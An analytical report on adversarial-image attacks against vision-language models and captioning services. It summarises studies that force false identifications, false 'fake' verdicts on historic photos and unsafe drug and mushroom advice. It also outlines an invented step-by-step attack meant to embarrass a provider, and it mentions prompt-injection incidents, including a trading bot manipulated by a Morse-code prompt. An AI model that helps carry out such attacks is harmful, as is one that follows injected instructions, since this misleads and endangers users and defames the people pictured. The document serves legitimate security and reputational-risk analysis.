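The first column matters most for reputation. The second includes harmless answers, such as failing to recognise the person. The study gives no rates for the unaltered photos, so some of these failures may have nothing to do with the attack, but a model is very unlikely to give the attacker's chosen name by accident.

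The choice of pair made a large difference. Attacks worked better between people of the same gender, and photos of men altered towards women produced the chosen name only 23% of the time. The rate was 62% between the white celebrities and also between the two South Asian ones, but never above 29% for pairs that included a Black celebrity. The South Asian figure rests on only two people and eight answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that pose, camera angle and skin tone could explain the differences. An attacker who can pick a well-matched photo will do better than the averages in the table.

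The results also depended on the maximum change allowed. At 4 grey levels, the four models almost never gave the chosen name, and they gave it much more often at 16 levels than at 8.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers altered a screenshot of a news article about an arrest for drug dealing, using a photo of Musk as the target. In all five attempts, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus both named Musk as the person in the article. He had nothing to do with the arrest, but both models had correctly identified the face in the target photo. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick named neither Musk nor the man who had been arrested.

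A web search might not correct such an error. When the team ran a Google reverse image search on a photo of Trump that had been altered to be identified as Musk, the results were about Musk.

### A false judgement about the picture

General vision-language models also answer questions about a picture, including whether it is real. Zhang and colleagues tested this with photographs of eight well-documented events, including the Moon landing, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau. They altered each photograph to bring its embedding close to that of the words "fake news". Then they asked six models, five times per picture, whether it was authentic, and used GPT-4o mini to count the answers describing the event as fake.

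| Model | Answers that called the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the false answer at least once. Zhang and colleagues write that all models except Claude were fooled in most cases, but by their figures Qwen was fooled in just under half. Each percentage comes from 40 answers about only eight photographs. The Google model tested was its image-generating model, so we can't infer from its 100% how Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done.

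It isn't clear why the models gave this answer. The study's explanation is that the altered photographs register as something close to "fake news". But the photographs had been altered, so an answer such as "this image appears altered", which ChatGPT gave about the Moon landing, is in a sense correct. The models may have detected the noise and, because of it, answered wrongly about the event. A test could separate the two explanations by altering the same photographs by the same amount towards a neutral target and asking the question again, but the study doesn't report one. The result is equally embarrassing for the provider either way, but if the second explanation is right, an attacker has less control over the verdict than the table suggests.

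The evidence is clearer when a model makes a false judgement because it has misidentified an object. The researchers altered a photo of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a supplement for pregnant women. Asked whether the product was safe during pregnancy, five models said yes in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. The alteration changed pixel values by at most 32 grey levels. In another demonstration, Grok said that a death cap, a deadly mushroom, was safe to eat because the photo's embedding was similar to that of an oyster mushroom.

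Attacks on comparisons may need the smallest changes of all. Every model preferred an Apple Watch to a Samsung watch when shown the original photos. The team then altered the Apple photo towards a toy watch made of candy, by at most 4 grey levels, and most models switched to the Samsung. Attacks on names failed at the same limit. The test covered only one pair of watches, but the difference makes sense because a slight shift can change a choice between two answers, while an attack on a name has to produce exactly the right one.

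False judgements are mainly a risk for services that take questions, as TalkBack and Grok on X do. If a service only describes images, its output will rarely include a judgement on whether a photo is genuine or a mushroom is edible. It might still wrongly label the mushroom as an oyster mushroom, which could be just as dangerous to someone who relies on the description.

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on the newer models that have since replaced the tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The results of M-Attack-V2 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7 give little reason to expect that the problem has gone away, but they measure only wrong descriptions, not names or verdicts.

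### An offensive phrase

The strongest evidence that a captioner can produce offensive words comes from an attack with full access. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, attacked BLIP, an open captioner, by changing a few of the square patches into which its encoder divides a picture. The aim was to find one set of changes δ, confined to the same patches in every picture, that minimises

−Σ log p("a picture of a [word]" | x + δ)

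The sum runs over a small set of photos x, and p is the probability that BLIP assigns to the whole phrase. Parekh used 20 photos to craft a set of patches for each word, then pasted the patches into 50 other photos and counted how often the attack succeeded.

The table shows the average success rates for three kinds of chosen word, recalculated from the results for individual words:

| Patches changed, out of 577 | Harmless words | Insults and slurs | Slang versions of slurs |
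|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 45% | 34% |
| 5 | 83% | 86% | 76% |
| 7 | 94% | 93% | 95% |

Parekh reports 94%, 96% and 95% for seven patches, a range of 94% to 96%. The middle figure doesn't match its table, whose rows average about 93%, but the discrepancy hardly matters because every offensive word on the list appeared in at least 82% of cases.

Seven patches cover only about 1.2% of the picture, but they can still be visible. The original version of the method doesn't limit how much the pixels inside a patch may change, and *CaptionFool* doesn't state a limit. One published caption mentions a green dot next to the chosen word, and that dot may well be one of the patches.

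The phrase "arbitrary target captions" in the paper's summary overstates the result. In the examples, the chosen word appears inside a sentence that the attacker didn't fully control. When the word was "bottle", for instance, one caption was "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". Success therefore seems to mean that the word appeared, not that BLIP wrote the complete target phrase, though one word may be enough for an insult.

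A provider shouldn't assume that a word is out of reach because no one has ever seen the service use it. *CaptionFool* made BLIP use "embonpoint", an old-fashioned word for plumpness, in its captions for 94% of the test photos. BLIP would hardly ever use this word unprompted, but it was in the vocabulary, and an attacker who could read its probability could raise it. This result changes the earlier conclusion that a captioner can't go beyond its training, which was why Chen and colleagues took their targets from captions the model had already written.

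But *CaptionFool* needs the probability of every word and the gradient for every pixel, which a commercial service doesn't reveal. Parekh tested only BLIP and leaves other models and black-box versions to future work. The study shows what an attacker with this access can make a captioner say, but it doesn't test whether an outsider could do the same without it.

There is little black-box evidence that an attacker can make a captioning service produce offensive captions. Zeng and colleagues mention hate speech and political slogans as possible outputs in their introduction, but their published examples are all everyday scenes. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports the closest result: altered images made open models more likely to continue a provocative text in a toxic way. However, the researchers supplied that text, the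 models weren't writing captions, and no commercial service was tested. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial images can get past automatic content filters, so a filter does not rule out an offensive result.

A caption can be offensive because of the photo it is attached to, even if none of its words are offensive, as when a service identifies an innocent man as a drug dealer or describes a person as something degrading. A black-box attacker is far more likely to produce this kind of caption than one containing a slur, because each part of it would accurately describe some other picture. The tests on names and objects are therefore better evidence of the danger to a provider than the search for slurs.

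### An exact sentence

Some of the most damaging outputs would require exact wording. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), a study of more robust image encoders, used three target captions in its tests, none of which describes a picture: a web link, "Please Reset Your Password", and "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore".

Attackers with inside knowledge of a captioning model have been able to make it produce exact sentences for years. Chen and colleagues did this with full access to the model, and Lapid and Sipper did it with access to the encoder alone. But their target sentences were captions of other pictures, not messages like these.

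Attacks are much less effective without access to the model's internals. Huang and colleagues compared the captions of their altered pictures with ten target sentences, using a version of BLEU that checks sequences of up to four words. On a scale from 0 to 100, the four open models averaged between about 10 and 18. Huang and colleagues write that the responses "closely match" the targets, but scores this low mean that the captions contained few of the targets' longer phrases. A caption can still convey the target's content in different words, as the shark example shows.

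Zeng and colleagues came closer on their two open captioners, and in a few cases reached the target word for word, with sentences built from words already within the captioner's reach. (Their BLEU scores aren't comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, since even their unaltered photos scored 24 on the same scale.)

A more basic problem with a transfer attack is that the attacker can choose which picture the service appears to describe, but not the wording of the caption. Longer captions make this worse, because a current model that writes three sentences about a photo will almost certainly add details the attacker didn't choose.

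### What gets in the attacker's way

Text in the picture was the most reliable obstacle to the attack in the ETH Zurich study, because current models read well. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photo in a news article, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, including the words. Even then, the question "what does this article say about the person?" led the model to read the headline, look up the article and give the right name. The text on medicine boxes also hinders the attack, so the drug examples needed four times the usual budget. A service that describes screenshots, posters or packaging may therefore be harder to fool than one that mostly describes holiday photos.

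GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to name anyone in the test with ten celebrities, and again when the article was about a drug arrest. The researchers then repeated the article test with a report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, which gave Ahn's name in the text. Both models named Musk in every attempt, as did Grok, Qwen and Gemini. Only Llama 4 Maverick answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the earlier refusals had to do with the crime. If so, a model may decline to name people when the accusation is serious but still misidentify them in ordinary news.

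Long answers can expose an attack because they mention details of the picture the model seems to have received. In one example, the team altered a photo of worn-out shoes towards a pair of Nike Air Jordans. Grok recommended the old shoes and praised their "Air Jordan styling", which would puzzle anyone who could see them. When asked about an altered photo of the painkiller Tylenol, Grok 4.2 warned of harm to the baby, then discussed Roaccutane by name. When instructed to answer in one sentence, it gave the same false warning without mentioning Roaccutane. An attacker can only shorten the answer this way if the service accepts instructions. Revealing details also help only people who can compare the answer with the picture, which most screen reader users can't do.

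The attack also leaves traces in the image. With changes capped at 8 grey levels, the traces in the ETH examples range from barely noticeable to fairly obvious, and are easier to see at high resolution. They often look like the target. When the team started from random noise and aimed for the text "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a figure that resembled Musk with a cigarette, along with readable pieces of the words. Zhang and colleagues think this resemblance partly explains why the images fool so many different models. If they are right, an attacker would find it hard to remove the traces and keep the effect.

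Models can also detect these traces, but they don't use them unless asked. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an AI-generated picture of a woman next to a copy altered towards a man. Claude described two people of different genders, and Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake. When the researchers then asked which picture had been manipulated, all three models chose the right one and pointed to the noise, but they still didn't recognise it as a copy of the other.

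## Why would a forced caption count against the provider?

A forced caption can harm the person in the picture, the user who relies on the description, or the company that runs the service. Grok falsely named Elon Musk as the man in an article about a drug arrest, which could have harmed Musk, and described a death cap as safe to eat, which could have harmed anyone who ate the mushroom. The provider's reputation suffers only if people see the caption, find it wrong or offensive, and hold the company responsible.

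Each of these harms can occur without the others. If a blind user acts on a false but believable description and nobody ever compares it with the photo, the provider's reputation does not suffer. An absurd insult attached to a family photo can embarrass the company even if it deceives no one.

An attacker who wants to embarrass the provider needs people to notice that the caption is wrong, but misleading users works only if they believe it. In the ETH Zurich study, Zhang and colleagues count an attack as a success only if the exchange looks ordinary to an observer. They see it as a weakness when a long answer reveals the manipulation, as when Grok named Air Jordans while recommending some worn-out shoes. That detail would help someone trying to make Grok look foolish.

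Security specialists separate the harms in a similar way. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The "External Harms" entry in version 2026.07 covers harm to an organisation, its users and the general public. It defines reputational harm as "a degradation of public perception and trust in organizations", with scandals and false impersonations as examples. Damage to an individual victim's reputation comes under user harm. In the drug arrest example, the damage to Musk's reputation would be a user harm and the damage to xAI's a reputational harm.

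Each entry also has a maturity rating. Reputational harm is rated "Demonstrated", while the other four harms under the same heading, including financial harm and user harm, are rated "Realized". This suggests that MITRE knows of demonstrations but of no real attacks. That is odd, because MITRE's case studies include Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages, to considerable public backlash (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*). The rating does fit adversarial images, since there appears to be no documented case of anyone using one to damage a captioning provider's reputation.

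### From a one-sentence claim to an argument

Attack papers usually assert the harm in a sentence without elaborating. Zeng and colleagues mention political slogans and hate speech. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) warns of harmful content produced "while maintaining the appearance of legitimate model responses". Parekh cites Tay, the chatbot Microsoft shut down within 24 hours, but Tay picked up its language from users' messages, not from altered images.

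The ETH study gives a more specific example. The researchers showed Grok 4.2 a photo of Musk and a photo of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo that they had altered, using a picture of an overweight person as the target. Asked who was in better shape, Grok chose Musk and cited his "leaner physique". Musk runs the company that makes Grok, and Zhang and colleagues say such an answer could harm the reputation of a model like Grok by suggesting strong biases. They call the example relatively low-stakes and did not test how an audience would react.

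Spelled out, the argument for reputational harm rests on four claims:

1. The caption appears under the provider's name.
2. People who look at the picture can't see that someone has manipulated it.
3. Other people can submit the same file and get the same caption, which a forged screenshot doesn't allow.
4. People take a racist, political or defamatory caption as a sign of what the system or its maker is like.

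If all of this is true, the audience will blame the provider for words that an attacker chose.

### Whose name is on the caption?

Grok's replies on X clearly come from Grok, and an Android user knows that TalkBack is a Google product. In Word, however, the document's author sees the caption first and can delete it, and any caption left in goes out under the author's name. An app for blind people may run on another company's model without its users knowing. The app's maker would then get the first complaints, although a journalist could easily find out who supplied the model.

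Providers can also point to their notices that descriptions may be inaccurate, but these probably do little to excuse a caption that insults the person in the photo. They prepare people for errors like mistaking a sofa for a bed.

### Can people see the manipulation?

Some can, if they look, as the test by Zhao and colleagues showed. A journalist who suspects a trick will zoom in.

But the attacker doesn't need an invisible change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real product where an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original. They concluded that subtlety can help attackers deny what they did or keep an attack going for longer, but is rarely essential.

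Their reasoning applies well to an attack on a provider's reputation. The attacker chooses the photo and nobody else has the original to compare it with, so the picture only has to pass as an ordinary photo. Many people would blame some graininess on a cheap phone camera. Zhang and colleagues place more weight on invisibility because they are mainly concerned with users who trust the answer and get no sign that the model has mistaken the picture for another. Someone who finds the caption ridiculous may look harder at the photo, but would still need to know that such attacks exist to recognise one.

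### A forged screenshot is cheaper

Anyone can fake a screenshot of an offensive caption in a few minutes. Gilmer and colleagues raise the same problem with a common example from the research, subtly altering a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning, and works every time.

Forged screenshots have already caused trouble for Google. In May 2024, its search engine began showing many users AI-written summaries called AI Overviews, some of them absurd. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, software developer Simon Willison (2024) called this kind of bug a significant reputational threat. He had heard that companies developing language models talk internally about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. In its response, *AI Overviews*, Google admitted to some odd and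 erroneous answers but also complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots".

According to Quartz, Google said that the faked results "never appeared" and encouraged people to run the searches themselves. This was a good defence, but a provider can't use it against an adversarial image that works, because people who check will see the offensive caption.

Still, the forgeries succeeded without passing any check. The same Quartz article presents as real a summary suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, then quotes Google's statement that the fakes included dangerous results about depression. If a forgery can get into a news report, an attacker who wants the provider mocked for a day has little reason to craft an adversarial image.

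The attacker has other easy options. They can ask a general vision-language model for a rude description and crop the request out of the screenshot, or wait for a genuine mistake, which requires no adversarial image. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes how Grok repeatedly called an ordinary edited photo of a White House dinner authentic, and users mocked it. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the photo, and Copilot cited insufficient evidence.

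An adversarial image is worth the extra work mainly when the attacker expects people to check the caption, wants to choose what it describes, and can't get that description by asking for it. The attack papers imply a much wider set of cases.

### Will other people get the same caption?

People who try the file may not get the insulting caption every time, because many services choose their words partly at random. But if the file produces that caption on 40% of runs, someone who tries it three times has a 78% chance of seeing it at least once, and five tries raise the chance to 92%. Some people will try the file once, get a normal caption and call the story a fake, which helps the provider at first. But a journalist who gets the insulting caption even once has a real result to publish, and other people's failures don't disprove it.

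Social networks also shrink and compress pictures, so a photo saved from a post is not the file the attacker made. This hardly matters if the network's own assistant writes the caption, because everyone asks about the same processed copy. The attacker can test that copy in advance from a private account, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Their demonstrations included the version of Grok built into X. If people take the saved photo to another company's service, the compression may have removed the effect. The attacker can then offer the original file without seeming suspicious, since an honest user might do the same.

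The provider can block the file as soon as someone reports it, after which attempts to reproduce the caption will fail. But by then other people may have published their own results, and the attacker can release another version of the image. Providers also don't always react quickly. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI in February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no response. A company would probably respond faster to an embarrassing post with a million views than to a message to its security team.

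A forced caption's advantage over a forged screenshot lasts from the first post until the provider blocks the file or changes the model. The advantage is greatest when the caption appears on the same platform as the picture.

### What do people read into the caption?

People may simply see a forced caption as a malfunction. If a service describes a cake as a dog, few will infer anything about the provider's attitudes. The argument works only for captions that fit something people already suspect. Grok's answer about Musk and Ronaldo fits the suspicion that a company would build its assistant to flatter its boss, and a racist caption recalls earlier scandals over racist photo labels.

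Such a conclusion can be reasonable. The provider chooses the training data and the rules for what its model may write, so an offensive caption on an ordinary photo can reflect those choices. The conclusion is mistaken when the image is adversarial, because the model would have given the unaltered photo a normal caption. The audience can't easily tell the two cases apart.

The provider's best reply is to show that someone manipulated the image. People who accept this explanation have little reason to call the model racist, but they have learned that an outsider can choose its captions. For a service that describes the world to blind people, this may be the more serious complaint. Website defacement is comparable, since most visitors understand that the owner of a hacked site didn't write the hacker's slogan. *MITRE's Defacement* nevertheless lists distrust of the system and doubts about its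 integrity as possible results. The entry doesn't measure how many visitors lose trust, so the comparison shows only that the harm is plausible.

### The holiday photo

The following case is invented, but its technical steps are similar to those in published tests.

An attacker has a photo of a family of four lying on a beach and wants a captioning service to call the family pigs, so they choose a photo of pigs on a beach as the target. The caption would contain no slur and would be a fair description of the target photo. The attacker uses public models to craft several versions of the family photo and tries them privately. The service captions the best one "Four pigs lying on a sandy beach" in two runs out of five.

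The attacker then opens a new account on a social network and posts the photo with a screenshot of the caption, writing that a blind grandmother wanted to know what the family's holiday looked like. Some readers call the screenshot a fake, and 200 of them save the photo and submit it to the service. The network's compression has weakened the effect, so the saved copy works only one time in five. About 40 people get the caption about pigs, and many of them post their own screenshots. The other 160 get a caption about a family on a beach, or something vague, and have little to post.

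A journalist sees the argument and asks for the original file. This is realistic, because reporters and fact-checkers already test AI systems on suspicious pictures. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, gave several chatbots fake content and false claims and published the misinformation they returned. Our journalist submits the photo five times and gets the caption about pigs twice. If the screenshot had been forged, the journalist could not have reproduced the caption, and the story would have ended there.

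If the journalist doesn't investigate further, they can truthfully report that the service described a family as pigs. Readers will probably assume that it does this to other families too.

A more careful journalist would try other beach photos, including some of the same family, and get normal captions. They might zoom in and notice the alteration, which Zhang and colleagues say can be apparent in high-resolution pictures. They might also try rival services. If those services describe a family, the first provider looks worse, as Grok did over the state dinner photo. If they describe pigs too, the problem isn't limited to one company, and the shared error suggests that the file is the cause.

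The journalist then asks the provider for a comment. Its engineers find the noise pattern, block the file and explain that someone crafted the image to fool the model. If the provider replies before publication, the article may become a story about a hoax, or about how easily the service can be fooled. If it replies a day later, it has to correct a story people have already shared. In either case, screenshots of the caption stay online after the file is blocked.

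The attack could fail at several points, and it puts the provider's reputation at risk only if it fails at none of them. The post might attract no attention, compression might remove the effect, or the journalist might notice that the account is new and that no grandmother can be found.

### Who would want to do this?

People provoke AI systems with strange inputs and doctored pictures, but it is conjecture that they would also use adversarial images. Raff and colleagues calculate a company's exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. For black-box attacks that alter a model's input, they judge the probability low and the cost anywhere from low to high. They also complain that it isn't clear who would want to carry out many supposedly real-world attacks.

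Pranksters are the best-documented group. Search Engine Land quotes Google's complaint about nonsensical searches "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results" from AI Overviews. *Lead Stories' Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (September 2026) reported on an account, labelled as parody, that posted fake newspaper headlines and asked Grok whether the stories were real. The pictures only had to look like screenshots of a newspaper. Most pranksters will presumably stick to such simple methods unless someone publishes a tool for making adversarial images that is as easy to use as a photo filter.

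Activists might want to show that a company's AI doesn't deserve people's trust. The closest precedent is website defacement, which hacktivists use to spread political messages. An activist could even reveal the trick afterwards, because the ease of the manipulation would support their point. The provider's best defence, showing that the image was manipulated, would therefore not hurt an activist as it would most other attackers.

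Someone who wants to prove that an AI company is hostile to their political party could alter a photo of their own candidate so that the service describes the candidate as something degrading. They would need to be able to deny altering the photo, so a subtle change would be more useful to them than to a prankster. No source discussed here documents such an attempt.

A competitor would gain the most directly, but discovery could bring it a lawsuit and a scandal of its own. Images crafted on public encoders often fool several companies' models at once, so the competitor would also have to find an image that fooled the rival's service but not its own, and hope that this remained true after the next update.

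## How much damage does it do, and whom do people blame?

There appears to be no documented case of an adversarial image embarrassing a captioning service's provider. Estimates of the damage therefore rest on similar events, mainly unprovoked labelling mistakes and cases where users got chatbots to behave offensively. After one racist label, the company apologised publicly and kept a search feature switched off for at least eight years. In experiments, people judged a company less harshly for a computer program's mistake than for an employee's, but not when the program was of the kind that now writes captions. None of these experiments tested whether people blame a provider less once they learn that an outsider altered the picture.

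### Looking for a real case

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms involving AI. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026), and by the end of July its incident numbering had reached 1,618. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (2026) lists the titles of the 148 incidents added in those months, and none describes an adversarial image used against a captioning service. The February to April roundup (Atherton, 2026) summarizes the previous 109 incidents by theme and doesn't describe such an attack either.

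A few entries do involve inputs crafted to manipulate an AI system. In May 2026, an X user reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. In the same month, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. Both attacks used text rather than images, and the attackers stood to gain more directly than they would from embarrassing a company.

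The lack of a case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The database relies on published reports, and Atherton warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. A successful attack could also look like an ordinary mistake. In March 2026, Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified a genuine photo of a graveyard as a picture of an unrelated disaster. The photo was taken after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Nothing suggests anyone had altered it, but a database entry about an altered photo might read much the same.

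In the closest precedent, Google Images reportedly showed antisemitic pictures to people who searched for "Jewish baby strollers". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1057* attributes this to an alleged coordinated hate campaign. In the alleged campaign, as with a forced caption, outsiders made a provider's product answer a harmless request with something offensive. But they did it by influencing which pictures the search found, without making any model misread a picture.

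### Insults without an attacker

In May 2015, Google released its Photos app, which labelled the people, places and objects in users' pictures. A few months later, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), a Black software engineer named Jacky Alciné tweeted that the app kept classifying photos of him and a friend as "gorillas". Digital Trends reported that the error affected a whole collection of photos. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", and an executive promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

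Google apologised again in 2020, after its Cloud Vision service labelled a hand-held thermometer "gun" in a photo of a dark-skinned person but "electronic device" in a similar photo of a light-skinned person. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, quotes the company's statement that the result was unacceptable. Google's investigation found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones".

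In 2021, Facebook asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The video was more than a year old when one viewer got the prompt. A friend of that viewer posted a screenshot of the prompt and appealed to contacts at the company to act, according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*. Facebook apologised and switched the feature off.

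The companies' technical responses differed more than their apologies:

| Case | What the company changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | Removed the labels "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" | All four for over two years; the app still couldn't find gorillas after eight |
| Google Cloud Vision, 2020 | Adjusted its confidence scores for firearms | No withdrawal reported |
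| Facebook, 2021 | Disabled the feature behind the prompt | No return date reported |

The lost labels may be the most lasting damage. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reports that Apple's photo app couldn't find gorillas either, and attributes this to a fear of repeating Google's mistake. OECD's *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address Racial Bias* (2023) reports that both companies disabled gorilla recognition, although the 2015 scandal was Google's alone. If an attacker used one picture to provoke a similar ban in a captioning service, blind users would get worse descriptions for years.

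Google found the firearm error across skin tones, and Apple's photo labels show the same pattern. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril reports that an iPhone had put pictures of Black people under "Animal", and that a white colleague's children had received the same label. The label is far more hurtful to Black people because racists have long compared them to animals. So a provider can't judge the likely damage from the error rate alone.

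In these cases the public saw what it would see after an attack, an image system attaching an insult to an ordinary picture, but the cause was different. Alciné's photos were unaltered and the app failed on a whole collection of them, so the criticism of Google was justified. A provider that can prove someone tampered with a photo has a defence that Google lacked, so these cases probably overstate the damage a forced caption would do once people know about the tampering.

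### Offence that users provoked

The attacker's role has a closer parallel in the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted less than a day on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, some of them through its "repeat after me" function, which let anyone dictate its words. In its apology, Microsoft described a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Apart from a brief, accidental return a week later, Tay stayed offline.

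Microsoft had another such case in October 2023, when users of its Bing Image Creator made pictures of cartoon characters carrying out the 11 September 2001 attacks. The OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023) includes a headline from the website Softonic that begins "Microsoft's AI is creating images of Kirby" and does not mention the users who asked for the pictures.

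In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. A few days later, xAI apologised and blamed a change to its own system that had been live for 16 hours. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts over insults to President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report the chatbot to the European Commission. The scandal damaged xAI's image, but two days after the apology, the US Department of Defense still announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

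Microsoft and xAI both took responsibility in public, even though users had played a part. The analogy has limits, because Tay and Grok wrote offensive text in response to other text, over many messages, and xAI's own instructions were a main cause in Grok's case. An adversarial image can produce one bad caption from a service that describes every other picture normally. But people may find it harder to recognise the attacker's part in a forced caption than they did with Tay, because Tay's users could see each other's requests, while the change to an adversarial image is hard to spot.

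Famous scandals are also unrepresentative. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with a tagged response, meaning a public acknowledgement by those allegedly responsible or by another party. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses, even though the system's developer and operator were known. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and probably missed some, so the true share is likely to be higher than 5%. Even so, a provider whose service produces an offensive caption may well face no public pressure to explain it. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do, so a person insulted by a caption may have less leverage than a company would.

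### Do people forgive a machine?

In a series of experiments in *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) told some participants that an algorithm had caused a company's mistake and others that employees had. Participants then rated the brand on five pairs of words, such as bad/good and harmful/beneficial. In some experiments, they could also donate money through the company.

The participants were usually more lenient towards an algorithm. In a test with 403 people, an investment firm scored 4.55, apparently on a scale of 1 to 7, after an algorithm lost customers' money and 3.63 after a financial manager did. Firms that had made no mistake scored 5.55 with an algorithm and 5.31 with a manager, so the brand's score was still a full point lower after an algorithm's error. Srinivasan and Abi report no significant overall effect of making a mistake, but their averages and standard deviations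 imply a very large one.

One experiment is especially relevant because it tested reactions to offensive wording. In its scenario, an electronics retailer ran a charity campaign with a slogan about destroying "the Chinese Virus", then apologised and changed it. The 157 participants could donate part of their 150-cent payment through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents when a computer had designed the advertisement and 8 cents when managers had.

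Srinivasan and Abi explain the leniency by how much of a mind people see in the culprit. In an experiment about faulty cars, participants rated the algorithm lower than employees on abilities such as planning and telling right from wrong, by 3.65 to 4.87. They also held it less responsible, by 4.53 to 5.11. If this explanation is right, the leniency should shrink when the algorithm seems more human. Four further experiments tested this:

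| Mistake | Version | Brand score, algorithm | Brand score, employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses | Ordinary program | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| | Program named "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive tweets shown on Twitter | Ordinary program | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| | Program that learns from data | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Unfair university rejections | Error in test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| | Error in judging personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
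| Bad fashion advice | No interaction with customers | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| | Interaction with customers | 3.41 | 3.48 |

In each case the ordinary program's advantage disappeared, and in the university case people judged the algorithm more harshly than the employees. Today's captioning services have several of the features that removed that advantage. They all learn from data, and those built on general assistants often have a name and answer follow-up questions. Grok's reply about whether Musk or Ronaldo was in better shape was also a matter of judgement. TalkBack's description button seems less human, but Google presents it as AI, so its users may not be any more forgiving. In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks reports Srinivasan's advice that companies that give a program a name and a personality should watch more closely for errors and plan how to respond.

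The explanation is less well supported than the pattern. Participants rated the error by "Charles" as only slightly more human than the ordinary program's error, at 4.26 compared with 4.15. For the Twitter program that learns, the difference was also too small to be statistically significant. Perhaps people expect more from a named or learning system, or find it more worrying. Most participants came from an online platform that pays people small sums to answer surveys, and all the experiments took place before ChatGPT made such systems familiar.

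They also compared a machine's mistake with an employee's, but a provider would want to know whether people blame it less for a caption forced by an attacker than for an ordinary mistake.

Srinivasan and Abi also tested promises of future supervision. After the carmaker's algorithm failed, its brand scored 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers. After an error by employees, the promise of supervision by managers scored higher. This suggests that people would respond better to "our engineers have added an automatic check" than to "our staff will now review captions". But the experiment concerned a safety defect in cars, and people may want a human to review descriptions that insult other people.

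### Victim of tampering or careless company?

Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory deals more directly with outside attackers. It holds that the damage to an organisation's reputation depends largely on how much responsibility people assign to it. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) summarise this as a judgement about whether the cause lay inside or outside the organisation and how far the organisation could have controlled the failure.

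Coombs grouped crises by the answers:

- In a victim crisis, such as a natural disaster, a false rumour or product tampering, people assign little responsibility to the organisation.
- In an accidental crisis, such as a technical fault, they assign some responsibility, but they accept that the harm was unintended.
- In a preventable crisis, such as one in which managers knowingly took a risk, they assign a lot, and the threat to the reputation is severe.

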